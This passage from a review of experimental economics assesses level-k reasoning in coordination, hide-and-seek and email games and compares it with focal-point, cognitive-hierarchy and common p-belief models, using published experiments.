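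Equality works better as a guide. Across the 18 Trento games, more than a third of players chose the third circle if and only if it was at least as good for both players as the alternatives or divided the money more equally. The same rule gets the direction right in the four pie games from 2008. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the data, and this one fails at least once. In Van Elten and Penczynski's pie game with a coloured slice worth (6, 5), 48% chose that slice, presumably because of its colour, although it was neither more equal nor better for both.

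A rule of this kind predicts choices but doesn't show how people reached them. Suppose L0 players are drawn to equal divisions and, in the game with (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), pick the equal circle clearly more often than either of the others. L1 players then choose (9, 9), and so do players at every higher level. Faillo and colleagues doubt that such choices can be plausibly explained without players who are trying to coordinate. Yet liking an equal split requires no thought about what a partner will do, so these L0 players would be non-strategic. An apparent switch between modes of reasoning could then be a change in the starting point, L0. The messages from the X–Y games are better evidence for a real switch than any of the choices, because they show that players' arguments changed.

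Isoni and colleagues put the idea to a harder test in their 2017 paper. They wrote down a model in which each player can use either focal points or level-k reasoning, but not both at once, and is less likely to use focal points when she sees a conflict of interest. The model fitted the earlier evidence. It also implied that hiding the conflict should help, so they ran the disc game with three amounts of information:

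| What players know about the discs' values | Predicted coordination under the model |
|---|---|
| Everyone's values | Poor if interests conflict, good if all values are equal |
| Only their own values | Between those two |
| No exact values | As good as when all values are equal |

Players who knew only their own values could not tell whether they and their partner wanted the same disc. They coordinated no better than players in an open conflict, and if anything slightly worse, because they found it hard to ignore what each disc was worth to them, even though those values could not help them coordinate. Players who knew no exact values relied more on how near the discs were, but still coordinated less well than players who knew that all the values were equal.

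## Can one starting point serve for several games?

Isoni and colleagues wrote down their model before they collected the data that contradicted it. Researchers who fit a level-k model after seeing the data can choose whichever L0 makes the model fit. In a game with two roles, for example, they could assume that everyone is L0 and that L0 in each role chooses exactly as the subjects did. The model would then fit almost perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why the subjects made those choices.

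One safeguard is to check portability, meaning whether an anchor or a set of level shares fitted to one game also works in another. The L0s in the models so far have little in common. L0 guesses at random in the guessing game, tells the truth when players can talk, and leans slightly towards the higher payoff in the X–Y games. In their 2012 review, Crawford and colleagues listed portability among the questions needing more work.

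### Why hide where everyone looks?

The best case for a portable L0 comes from hide-and-seek. In experiments that Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller ran in the 1990s, one player hid a treasure in one of four boxes marked A, B, A, A, and another opened one box to look for it. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each box with equal probability, and the seeker wins a quarter of the time. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, pooled six versions of the game, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers. Hiders favoured the third box, the "central A", and seekers favoured it even more. A randomly drawn seeker would therefore find the treasure about 28% of the time.

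It's hard to see why hiders would choose the box where seekers were most likely to look. Quantal response equilibrium doesn't help, because it also predicts random choice in this game. Crawford and Iriberri explain the hiders' choice with an L0 that favours boxes that stand out, which are B because of its letter and the two end As because of their position. In their model, L0 is the same for hiders and seekers, and no real player is L0. In the version that fitted best, L0 chooses each end A more often than B, and central A least often. For example, it might choose the four boxes with probabilities 30%, 26%, 14% and 30%.

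An L1 hider avoids the boxes where an L0 seeker would look, so she chooses central A. An L1 seeker looks in the end As, where an L0 hider is most likely to have hidden the treasure. The higher levels follow from these choices. Where the table lists several boxes, players choose each equally often.

| Level | Share of players | Hider's choice | Seeker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 19% | Central A | Either end A |
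| L2 | 32% | B or central A | Central A |
| L3 | 24% | B or either end A | B or central A |
| L4 | 25% | Either end A | B or either end A |

All the L1 hiders and half the L2 hiders choose central A, which makes 35%. All the L2 seekers and half the L3 seekers choose it, which makes 44%. The model reproduces the rest of the data about as well:

| | First A | B | Central A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
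| Hiders, observed | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| Hiders, model | 21% | 24% | 35% | 21% |
| Seekers, observed | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |
| Seekers, model | 18% | 20% | 44% | 18% |

Some rival models fitted slightly better. In one, players are in equilibrium, but seekers enjoy choosing a conspicuous box and hiders dislike it. This model fits only if the hiders' dislike is nearly twice as strong as the seekers' liking, and no theory explains why it should be. Another assumes that L0 players avoid whatever stands out, but it fits only with an odd mix of levels: 36% L1, 9% L2, 36% L3 and 18% L4.

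Crawford and Iriberri also fitted each model to one version of the game at a time and used it to predict the other five. Their preferred model predicted more accurately than both of these alternatives, but a model with different L0s for hiders and seekers had a 10% lower error.

Crawford and Iriberri used some judgement in pooling the six versions. In two of them the boxes were numbered 1 to 4, and the pair treated 2 like B and 3 like central A. They left out games whose labels had pleasant or unpleasant associations, where the pattern was less clear.

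### From boxes to playing cards

Crawford and Iriberri tested whether the model carried over to other games by applying it to a card game that Barry O'Neill had studied in 1987. Each player secretly chooses an ace, a 2, a 3 or a joker. Player 1 wins if both play jokers or if they play two different number cards, with the ace counting as a number. Otherwise Player 2 wins. In equilibrium both play the joker 40% of the time. In the first round of O'Neill's experiment, the 25 people in each role played it much more often.

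Crawford and Iriberri kept the level shares from hide-and-seek and assumed that L0 favours the ace and the joker, which stand out by name and position. The prediction still depends on how strongly L0 favours each card:

| | Player 1 plays the joker | Player 2 plays the joker |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 56% | 64% |
| Equilibrium | 40% | 40% |
| Level-k, if L0 plays ace 30%, joker 30% | 56% | 51% |
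| Level-k, if L0 plays ace 35%, joker 35% | 49% | 56% |
| Level-k, if L0 plays ace 26%, joker 50% | 44% | 49% |

All three level-k predictions are better than equilibrium's, which is a success for level shares taken from another game. The rival model with likes and dislikes can't predict more than 40% in either role. But Crawford and Iriberri chose the L0 that best fitted O'Neill's data, so only the general idea that L0 favours conspicuous options carried over. They also tried the models on a similar game with five options, which had only ten people per role in each of two treatments, and none fitted well.

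### The same labels in four roles

In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) designed a stricter test that kept the labels the same but changed the players' goals. Coordinators won by choosing the same label as their partner, and mismatchers won by choosing a different one. Hiders and seekers played as before. If L0 responds only to the labels, it should be the same in all four roles.

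The experiment involved 280 students at the University of East Anglia and 36 sets of labels, 18 for four boxes and 18 for eight. Each set had an intended odd one out, or "oddity", such as "love" alongside "hate", "detest" and "dislike", or "rude" among words such as "polite" and "honest". Two hundred students played hide-and-seek, and the other 80 played the coordination and mismatching games. The computer shuffled the boxes' positions for each pair in each game, and students got no feedback until the end. The main analysis uses the hide-and-seek games that students played before switching roles.

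The test doesn't require researchers to guess what L0 finds salient. Every coordinator from L1 up chooses L0's favourite label, so if most coordinators choose the oddity, L0 must favour it. Suppose L0 also chooses the remaining labels equally often. An L1 mismatcher then avoids the oddity, an L2 mismatcher chooses it because L1 mismatchers avoid it, and so on. Working through the roles shows who chooses the oddity:

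| Level | Coordinator | Mismatcher | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| L2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| L3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| L4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At L1, L2 and L3, exactly one of the last three roles chooses the oddity. At L4, all three do. If the level shares are the same in every role, the average across mismatchers, hiders and seekers is therefore

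1/3 + (2/3)·*f*(4),

where *f*(4) is the share of L4 players. It can't be less than one third, whatever the mix of levels and however many boxes there are.

| Share choosing the oddity | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Mismatchers | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Hiders | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Seekers | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| Average of the last three roles | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Lowest average level-k allows | 33.3% | 33.3% |
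| The same, allowing for mistakes | 31.0% | 27.6% |

These figures exclude one set of labels in which Kabul was meant to be the oddity but more coordinators chose Venice. The allowance for mistakes is estimated from the coordinators who missed the oddity. Even with each of the last three roles at the top of its 95% confidence interval, the averages reach only 26.0% and 20.9%.

The model also predicts that the number of boxes will hardly matter. Going from four boxes to eight should lower the hiders' and mismatchers' shares by only 3 to 4 percentage points, because of mistakes. The actual drops were 6.4 and 7.4 points. The prediction doesn't require levels to be the same in every role, so its failure also counts against a model in which, for example, seekers reason further than hiders.

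### How impressive was the original fit?

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues then asked how easily Crawford and Iriberri's model could have fitted other results. They classified possible results by the hiders' favourite box, the seekers' favourite box, and which role chose its favourite more often. Treating the two end As as one category leaves three possible favourites for each role, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 patterns.

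They counted a level-k model as plausible if L0 favours B and the end As, L2 is more common than L1, and L3 is more common than L4. Crawford and Iriberri's own estimates narrowly miss the last condition, with 24.5% at L3 and 24.7% at L4. Plausible models can produce seven of the 18 patterns, or 39%, so a good fit is much weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

Crawford (2018), in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, objects that this count treats all 18 patterns as equally likely. Standard equilibrium models predict the same behaviour from hiders and seekers, so a difference between the roles is surprising unless people reason in steps. This is a good argument against those models, but it doesn't make the test of level-k harder to pass.

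The pattern is only partly robust. In the games most like the original, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found that seekers chose the central box without the odd label 33% of the time and hiders chose it 26% of the time. Seekers still favoured that box, but hiders preferred the ends. In a German experiment with the labels A, B, A, A, 51% of seekers chose the central A, compared with 30% of hiders, who chose B almost as often.

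### Letting L0 depend on the role

Crawford replies that even a naive player can tell a coordination game from hide-and-seek. L0 is naive in that it doesn't model the details of how others respond to incentives, so it may still behave differently in different kinds of game.

With that change, the test would no longer count against the theory, but the change may violate the requirement that L0 be non-strategic. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues point out that the roles differ only in their strategic properties. An L0 hider who avoids conspicuous boxes because seekers will look there is already reasoning like an L1 player. Crawford and Iriberri made a similar observation about an earlier model of this kind, in which L0 behaved much like the L1 in their own model.

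Stefan Penczynski fitted a hide-and-seek model in which both L0 and the share of players at each level could differ by role. According to Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, the estimated levels were higher for seekers than for hiders, while L0 differed significantly in only one of six cases. But the puzzle was why hiders and seekers behave differently, and a model explains less of that difference if it assumes they think differently.

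### Leaving coordination games out

Crawford also replies that coordination games with labels often prompt team reasoning, so we shouldn't expect a level-k model to explain how people play them. Wolff (2019) found that people reason differently in coordination games than in other games with labels. If coordinators chose the oddity through team reasoning, we can't infer anything about L0 from their choices, and the first step of the argument for a minimum of one third fails.

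The remaining three roles still cause trouble. Suppose L0 avoids the oddity and chooses the other labels equally often. The same reasoning as before now gives an average of

(2/3)·(1 − *f*(4)).

At least two thirds of the players would have to be L4 to bring this down to the observed 21.8% and 16.4%. If L0 instead chooses all the labels equally often, hiders and seekers should choose the oddity equally often, but with four boxes seekers chose it nearly twice as often as hiders. So the simple model doesn't fit even when coordinators are left out, at least if L0 treats all the ordinary labels alike.

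It also has serious drawbacks, because level-k would no longer explain how people coordinate on heads or Grand Central Station, and researchers would need to know in advance which games prompt team reasoning. Crawford accepts these drawbacks and proposes a hybrid theory, with experiments to find out where each kind of thinking applies. He notes that team reasoning first needs a more general definition, because theorists have defined it only for pure coordination games.

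### Would a cognitive hierarchy do better?

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues excluded cognitive hierarchy models from their test. Crawford considers the difference between level-k and cognitive hierarchy models unimportant here, but the one-third minimum depends on it. In the level-k model, an L3 hider expects only L2 seekers, who avoid the oddity, so she hides there. In a cognitive hierarchy model, she also expects some L1 seekers, who look at the oddity, so she may hide elsewhere.

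Suppose there are four boxes, the mean level is 1.5, and L0 chooses the oddity 30% of the time and the others equally often. The predictions are then:

| Share choosing the oddity | Cognitive hierarchy | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 84% | 79% |
| Mismatchers | 32% | 23% |
| Hiders | 7% | 15% |
| Seekers | 40% | 28% |

The model puts the roles in the right order, and the average for the last three is 26%, well below one third. But it exaggerates the differences between them. With eight boxes and an L0 that chooses the oddity 20% of the time, the predicted average is 24%, while the observed average was 16.4%. Other values might fit better, though adjusting them separately for each set of labels would bring back the original problem. The model also relies on real L0 players, while Crawford and Iriberri estimated that there were none.

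### Measuring what stands out

Researchers could limit their freedom in choosing L0 by measuring salience instead of inferring it from play. In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff used the kinds of measurements described earlier, which put B first among the boxes A, B, A, A. None of them put central A alone in last place. A commercial program that predicts where people look, built on eye-tracking studies, produced a similar result, assigning 37% of visual attention to B, 24% to central A, and 20% and 18% to the ends. Crawford and Iriberri's L0 conflicts with all these measures because it favours the ends most and central A least.

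With measured salience as L0, the level-k model fits the hide-and-seek data poorly. Its typical error is about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for Crawford and Iriberri's version and 10 for random choice. Its estimated shares of players at each level are also hard to believe, with 38% at L0, 14% at L1, nobody at L2 and 48% at L3.

Wolff repaired the fit with a small change, assuming that a player who finds several boxes equally good chooses the more salient ones more often instead of choosing evenly. The typical error then falls to about 3 points, with all players between L1 and L3. The modified model fails, however, when the same boxes appear in a mismatching game. L1 and L3 mismatchers who start from the measured salience should choose the ends, and the shares fitted to hide-and-seek put at least 64% of players at those levels. But only a third of the 72 participants chose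 either end, while 40% chose central A.

Wolff concludes that Crawford and Iriberri's model also fails in the mismatching game, reporting that it predicts 22% for central A. That figure doesn't follow from their assumptions. Their L0 chooses central A least often, so L1 mismatchers choose it, L2 mismatchers spread out over the other three boxes, L3 mismatchers return to central A, and L4 mismatchers spread out again. Using the level shares from hide-and-seek, this gives:

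| | First A | B | Central A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatchers, predicted | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Mismatchers, observed | 15% | 26% | 40% | 18% |

So this L0 carries over quite well from hide-and-seek to mismatching, but not to coordination. It predicts that coordinators will choose the ends, but 69% chose B. Crawford would expect this failure if coordinators reason as a team. Crawford and Iriberri's model, which uses this L0, also did well across different hide-and-seek experiments. In an earlier version of Wolff's paper, it predicted the results of three A, B, A, A experiments from one another better than any of the models based on measured salience.

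An L0 that predicts well but doesn't match what people notice is hard to interpret. It may describe some other naive tendency, or it may just be a set of numbers that makes the higher levels fit the data. Letting each player have her own L0 doesn't solve this. When Wolff used each mismatcher's own estimate of what others would pick, the best-fitting model classified 91% of players as L0 and still wrongly predicted that B would be the most common choice.

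Wolff (2021) suggests a different source for the pattern. People's choices in these games bunch in much the same way as their bets in individual lotteries, where there is no opponent to outguess. Even hiders' choices bunch this way, though choosing a popular box is especially bad for them.

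## Does the model explain coordination that depends on who knows what?

In nearly all the games so far, both players could see the payoffs and knew that the other could see them too. People often have to coordinate without this shared knowledge. A hunter who has spotted a stag may not know whether her partner has spotted it, or whether her partner knows that she has. Level-k reasoning seems well suited to these situations because it consists of beliefs about beliefs, and it offers a solution to one of game theory's best-known paradoxes.

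### Two generals and an unreliable line

Computer scientists call the basic case the coordinated attack problem. Two generals in different places will win if they attack a weak enemy together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through messages that may get lost. Ariel Rubinstein turned the problem into a game in 1989, known as the email game. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, uses a version with these payoffs:

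| | Attack together | Attack alone | Don't attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enemy is weak** | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Enemy is strong** | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If both generals knew for certain that the enemy was weak, and knew that they both knew it, this would be a stag hunt with a threshold *p\** of two thirds.

The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only General 1 finds out which. If the enemy is weak, her computer emails General 2's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation. General 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance, say 10%, of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each general sees only how many messages her own computer has sent, then decides whether to attack.

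Fully rational generals never attack, however many messages get through:

1. If General 1's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so she doesn't attack.
2. If General 2's computer has sent nothing, either the enemy is strong or the first message got lost. The enemy is strong with a probability of 91%, so General 2 doesn't attack.
3. If General 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. It was the message with a probability of 53%, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. In that case General 2 has sent nothing and won't attack. General 1 therefore has at most a 47% chance of company, which is below two thirds, so she doesn't attack.
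4. If General 2's computer has sent one message, the same calculation applies, and so on for every later message.

After a hundred messages, both generals know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows it, and so on through many layers. But they don't have *common knowledge*, which requires infinitely many layers. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, give a short proof that no finite number of such messages can make it safe to act together. Suppose there were a smallest number of messages that was enough. The sender of the last one can't tell whether it arrived, so she has to allow that one fewer may have got through, which by assumption is not enough.

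Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave like this. He suspected that the paradox arises because people do not reason by mathematical induction as theorists do.

### How bounded reasoning lets the generals attack

Strzalecki makes this suspicion precise. He starts with an L0 who always attacks, whatever she has heard. An L1 general attacks if her computer has sent at least one message, because she then knows that the enemy is weak and expects the other general to attack. An L2 General 1 needs two messages. After only one, she thinks it more likely than not that General 2 has sent nothing, and an L1 General 2 who has sent nothing would stay put. Each further level carries the induction one step further:

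| Level | Messages General 1 must have sent before she attacks | Messages General 2 must have sent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 2 | 1 |
| L3 | 2 | 2 |
| L4 | 3 | 2 |
| L10 | 6 | 5 |

If most people are at L1 or L2, a few messages are enough for them to coordinate. But in the level-k model, no fixed number of messages is enough for every level, because the number required keeps growing with the level.

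In a cognitive hierarchy, the number of messages a general needs before attacking can stop growing as her level rises. Suppose the mean level is 1.5 and 10% of messages get lost. An L2 General 1 who has sent one message thinks there is a 40% chance that General 2 is at L0 and will attack regardless. This raises the overall chance she gives to General 2 attacking to 68%, just above the threshold, so she attacks. From L3 upwards, General 1 waits until she has sent two messages, but no level needs more than that, and one is enough for General 2 at every level. Strzalecki proves that such a limit exists whenever high-level players keep giving enough weight to opponents well below them. It exists even if some players can reason to unlimited depth, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their own share.

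The result depends on assuming an L0 who tends to attack. If L0 never attacks, neither does anyone else. If L0 attacks at random, higher levels attack only if L0's probability of attacking is above a threshold, as in any stag hunt, and here the threshold is two thirds. With a uniform L0, no higher level would attack after any number of messages, or even if the enemy's weakness were common knowledge. Bounded reasoning stops the induction from ruling out an attack, but the players' willingness to attack comes from the assumption about L0.

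### What people do with a few messages

Strzalecki cites an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the email game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds almost everyone attacked, and everyone did after six or more messages. As players gained experience, they waited for more and more messages before attacking, until they required more than the experiment allowed. Bounded reasoning fits the early rounds, and Rubinstein's equilibrium fits the later ones. Strzalecki suggests that players either revised their view of the others or had more time to think the game through.

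Bolander and colleagues removed the messages and built the uncertainty into a story about two coworkers who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to her office. Going to different places is far worse than both going to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to her office, because her coworker may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should therefore worry that her coworker will arrive at 8:50 and go to the office, and the same reasoning continues back to the earliest arrival time.

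If an L0 player goes to the canteen whenever she arrives before 9:00, each level of reasoning moves the latest safe arrival time for choosing the canteen ten minutes earlier, to 8:40 for L1 and 8:30 for L2. The 802 participants tried to meet in the canteen even with the shallowest shared knowledge, and they kept doing so after paying large penalties for missing each other. This suggests they did very little of the reasoning that leads to the office. Bolander and colleagues think that people who share some knowledge soon treat it as if it were common knowledge. This differs from the level-k explanation, in which people reason one or two steps and stop.

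Doubts about other people can still prevent coordination. In *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment* (Külpmann and Khantadze, 2016), two players tried to choose the same sector of a disc, and the better-paying option was harder to find. A player who found it could wonder whether her partner had found it too, or whether her partner trusted her to have found it. About 76% chose the better option. Another 9% avoided it because they doubted their partner's ability, and 9% because of higher-order doubts, such as whether their partner trusted them to find it. To tell these groups apart, the experimenters also had participants guess what others would choose when playing against themselves, a game in which only a player's own understanding matters.

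### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, varied what players knew about each other's knowledge more directly. Their four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In the two-player story, a baker can make dinner rolls and a butcher can make chicken wings, each for a guaranteed profit of 1. They can also make hot dogs together, which in one version earns each of them 1.1 on a good day and 0.4 on a bad day. Anyone who tries this alone earns 0. Even on a good day, the baker therefore needs to be about 91% sure that the butcher will join in for hot dogs to be worth the risk.

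Participants always learned that it was a good day for hot dogs. The conditions differed in what they heard about the other merchant. For a baker, they were:

- **Private knowledge:** a messenger has not seen the butcher and can't say what the butcher knows.
- **Secondary knowledge:** the butcher knows the price, but does not know that the baker knows it.
- **Tertiary knowledge:** the butcher knows the price and knows that the baker knows it, but does not know that the baker is aware of this.
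- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker has announced the price to everyone.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that only about 10% of participants tried to make hot dogs when they had private knowledge, and just under half did when they had either kind of shared knowledge. A much higher share tried after the loudspeaker announcement. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that justifies coordinating.

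### Four models of four numbers

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) used these data to compare level-k reasoning with a model based on *common p-belief*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it is true with probability at least *p*, everyone thinks with probability at least *p* that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. This means *p* can be no higher than the lowest of these probabilities. In the email game with 10% of messages lost, the highest possible *p* never rises above 47%, no matter how many messages arrive, which is below the generals' threshold of two thirds.

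A player can identify common *p*-belief in a fact without working through an infinite chain of beliefs, by finding a situation in which, whenever it occurs, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to both the situation and the fact. A loudspeaker announcement is such a situation, with *p* equal to 1, because everyone who hears it knows that everyone has heard it.

Krafft and colleagues compared four rules for deciding whether to make hot dogs:

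- **Iterated maximisation** is their level-k model. L0 takes the best joint action given her own beliefs, so she makes hot dogs if she is sure enough that it is a good day and ignores what her partner knows. Each higher level best-responds to the level below.
- **Iterated matching** also works in levels, but players choose hot dogs with a probability equal to their estimate that it is a good day and that a partner one level down will join in.
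- **Rational *p*-belief** players make hot dogs only if common *p*-belief in a good day exceeds the threshold of 91%.
- **Matched *p*-belief** players choose hot dogs with a probability equal to the highest common *p*-belief they perceive. If that is 50%, they make hot dogs half the time.

To turn the story into probabilities, Krafft and colleagues assumed that good days come 25% of the time, and that the messenger is equally likely to visit each merchant or not, and to reveal his plans or not when he does. These assumptions imply the following shares choosing hot dogs:

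| Condition | Iterated maximisation (*k* = 1) | Iterated matching (*k* = 3) | Rational *p*-belief | Matched *p*-belief | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0% | 2% | 0% | 25% | About 10% |
| Secondary | 100% | 53% | 0% | 50% | About half |
| Tertiary | 100% | 81% | 0% | 50% | About half |
| Common | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | High |

Matched *p*-belief had the lowest error and iterated matching the second lowest. The two models with maximising players made predictions that were too extreme. Krafft and colleagues relied most on the two middle conditions, where people behaved almost identically. In both, a player is completely unsure about one link in the chain, and common *p*-belief depends only on the weakest link. They found no version of iterated reasoning that predicted the same behaviour in the middle conditions and also predicted the other two well.

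They report informally that their conclusions stayed the same when L0 always made hot dogs or chose at random. This is easy to confirm for a random L0, because the level-k model then does worse. An L1 player would expect 0.55 from making hot dogs and 1 from working alone, so nobody at L1 or above would make hot dogs, even after the loudspeaker announcement.

The estimate of *k* = 1 also means little. When about half the participants choose hot dogs, a model that predicts everyone will and a model that predicts nobody will are wrong by about the same amount. The comparison is also hard on level-k because it puts everybody at the same level instead of allowing a mixture. With the L0 that Krafft and colleagues chose, the levels behave like this:

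| Condition | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Hot dogs | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Secondary | Hot dogs | Hot dogs | Alone | Alone |
| Tertiary | Hot dogs | Hot dogs | Hot dogs | Alone |
| Common | Hot dogs | Hot dogs | Hot dogs | Hot dogs |

A mixture of 10% L0, just under 40% L1, almost no L2 and the rest at L3 or above would fit quite well. But the shares that Costa-Gomes and Crawford estimated for their guessing games include many L2 players, and with those shares the model predicts that 60% would choose hot dogs with secondary knowledge and 98% with tertiary knowledge. A cognitive hierarchy with a mean level of 1.5 predicts 56% and 81%. Mixing levels makes the level-k predictions less extreme, but with typical shares of each level the model still predicts a gap between secondary and tertiary knowledge that the experiment did not find.

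The evidence for matched *p*-belief is also weak. Krafft and colleagues call their results "only suggestive" because they had four data points and no separate data to test the models on. They also chose some assumptions because they improved the fit. The model's prediction for private knowledge equals the assumed frequency of good days, so with the more neutral value of 50%, the model would have predicted no difference between private and shared knowledge. Their alternative reading of the private condition, in which the messenger might still visit the butcher, would also have predicted no difference. The model's predictions for the middle conditions are equal partly because Krafft and colleagues set both of the messenger's unknown chances to one half. If he were 70% likely to reveal his plans, the model would predict 50% with secondary knowledge and 70% with tertiary knowledge.

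In simulations based on the same data, computer agents that predicted their human partners' choices using matched *p*-belief did well at both low and high risk, while two simpler rules each did well at only one of the two.

Payoffs may be a bigger problem for level-k than the middle conditions. Krafft and colleagues report that changing the payoffs did not affect behaviour in Thomas and colleagues' two-player experiments. Players who maximise their expected payoff should respond to the threshold, as people did in Dal Bó and colleagues' stag hunts. Matched *p*-belief ignores payoffs, so it fits Thomas and colleagues' data but would not explain the stag-hunt results.

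### Do people follow the chain at all?

People might also treat secondary and tertiary knowledge alike because they find it hard to tell them apart. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested what people infer from stories such as one about two neighbours and a car crash. When the neighbours witnessed the crash together, participants were 88% confident on average that one of them knew about it. They were almost as confident about deeper beliefs, at 76% for "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash" and 73% for a thought with six layers.

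The experimenters then showed participants a thought with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether the character would be justified in believing it. When the event was public, 63% said yes, compared with 23% when only one neighbour knew what the other had seen. In a second study with animated videos, the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% for one each character had witnessed privately.

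De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people track a few layers of belief and also have a direct sense that an event is public, from which they infer the remaining layers. If so, the high rate of coordination after a loudspeaker announcement is little evidence of how many steps people can take. A level-k player whose L0 responds to good news would also coordinate after an announcement, but her model gives publicness no special role. Participants in these studies judged the thoughts of fictional characters rather than playing a game, so the studies don't show that people use this sense when they decide whether to coordinate.

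### When everyone has a different signal

Economists have tested level-k more thoroughly in *global games*, in which each player receives a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance from these games, and later theorists used them to study currency crises and bank runs. In equilibrium, each player attacks (for example, by selling the currency) if her signal is above a cutoff.

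*Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) applied level-k to an experiment of this type by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004). According to *Information quality and regime change* (Helland, Iachan and colleagues, 2021), the model fitted the data better than equilibrium did. But Kneeland had to assume an L0 who attacks more often than a uniform L0. If L0 makes every possible share of attackers equally likely, an L1 player holds the same beliefs as a player at the equilibrium cutoff, so the two models make the same prediction.

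Helland and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 160 students in Norway, in groups of ten. Each student could take a safe 20 points or attack. A successful attack earned *Y* points, where *Y* was a hidden number between 0 and 100, and a failed one earned nothing. The higher *Y* was, the fewer attackers the group needed, so when *Y* was 50, for example, it needed five. Each student saw a private estimate of *Y*, which was off by up to 10 points in one treatment and up to 20 in the other.

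In this game, equilibrium theory predicts that people with vaguer signals will attack more readily. In the first round they attacked less readily:

| Signal above which players attack | Accurate signals (within 10) | Vague signals (within 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium prediction | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Observed average | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| Level-k model, L1 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Level-k model, L2 | 33.8 | 42.7 |
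| Level-k model, equilibrium players | 52.1 | 51.7 |

In the level-k model, L0 always attacks, so L1 players attack readily and L2 players rely on them to do so. When signals are vaguer, L2 players find it harder to predict who will join in, so they are more cautious. Helland and colleagues estimated that 22% of the students were L1, 56% were L2 and 22% followed equilibrium. With these shares, the model's average cutoff rises from about 35 to 40 when signals become vaguer, roughly matching the observed rise.

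This is a better test than fitting each treatment separately, because L0 and the level shares stayed the same in both. The evidence is still modest. The observed rise in the cutoff had a p-value of 0.08 in a one-sided test. The model also had to assume that players were risk-averse, since without risk aversion it classified 71% of the students as equilibrium players. The estimated error rate was 94%, meaning that players in the fitted model strictly follow their level's rule in only 6% of decisions and otherwise compare expected payoffs with some noise.

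Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino found a similar reversal in a two-player game and explained it without level-k reasoning. They suggested that people who are less sure about the payoffs also become more pessimistic about what others will do. Both explanations predict more caution when signals are vague, so the reversal alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Private information and the urge to match

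If level-k describes how people handle private signals, it should fit about as well when a signal is private as when everyone can see it. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, found otherwise. Sixty students tried to choose a number close both to an unknown value *θ* and to a fraction *λ* of the other players' average. If *x* is a player's choice and *m* is the others' average, she earned

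2000 − (1 − *r*)(*x* − *θ*)² − *r*(*x* − *λm*)²,

with a minimum of 0. A higher *r* makes matching the others more important. Each student saw two equally accurate signals of *θ*. Everyone saw one of them, while the other was either public or private.

The researchers counted a student as following a level if her choices over five rounds were within 10 units of that level's prediction on average, on a scale where one signal is 0 and the other is 100.

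| Task | Second signal | *r* = 0.15 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the average | Private | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| Match half the average | Private | 8% | 12% | 19% |
| Match half the average | Public | 6% | 18% | 91% |
| Match half the average, choosing between the signals | Public | 5% | 18% | 86% |

The level-k model did very well when both signals were public and matching mattered most, conditions that make the task close to the guessing game. It did badly everywhere else. Part of the contrast between high and low *r* may come from how the researchers counted. When *r* is 0.95 and the signals are public, L1 chooses about 26, L2 about 15 and L3 about 10, so the levels cover a wide range of numbers. When *r* is 0.15, they all choose about 46, and a student can miss that number by misjudging *θ*, however well she reasons about other people.

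The same objection doesn't apply to the contrast between public and private signals. At each level, the model predicts the same choices for a player who has to match the whole average with a private signal as for one who has to match half the average with public signals. Yet at an *r* of 0.95, only 21% followed a level with the private signal, compared with 91% with public signals. A student with a private signal has to estimate what the others have seen before she can work out what they will do, and few seem to have done this in the way the model assumes.

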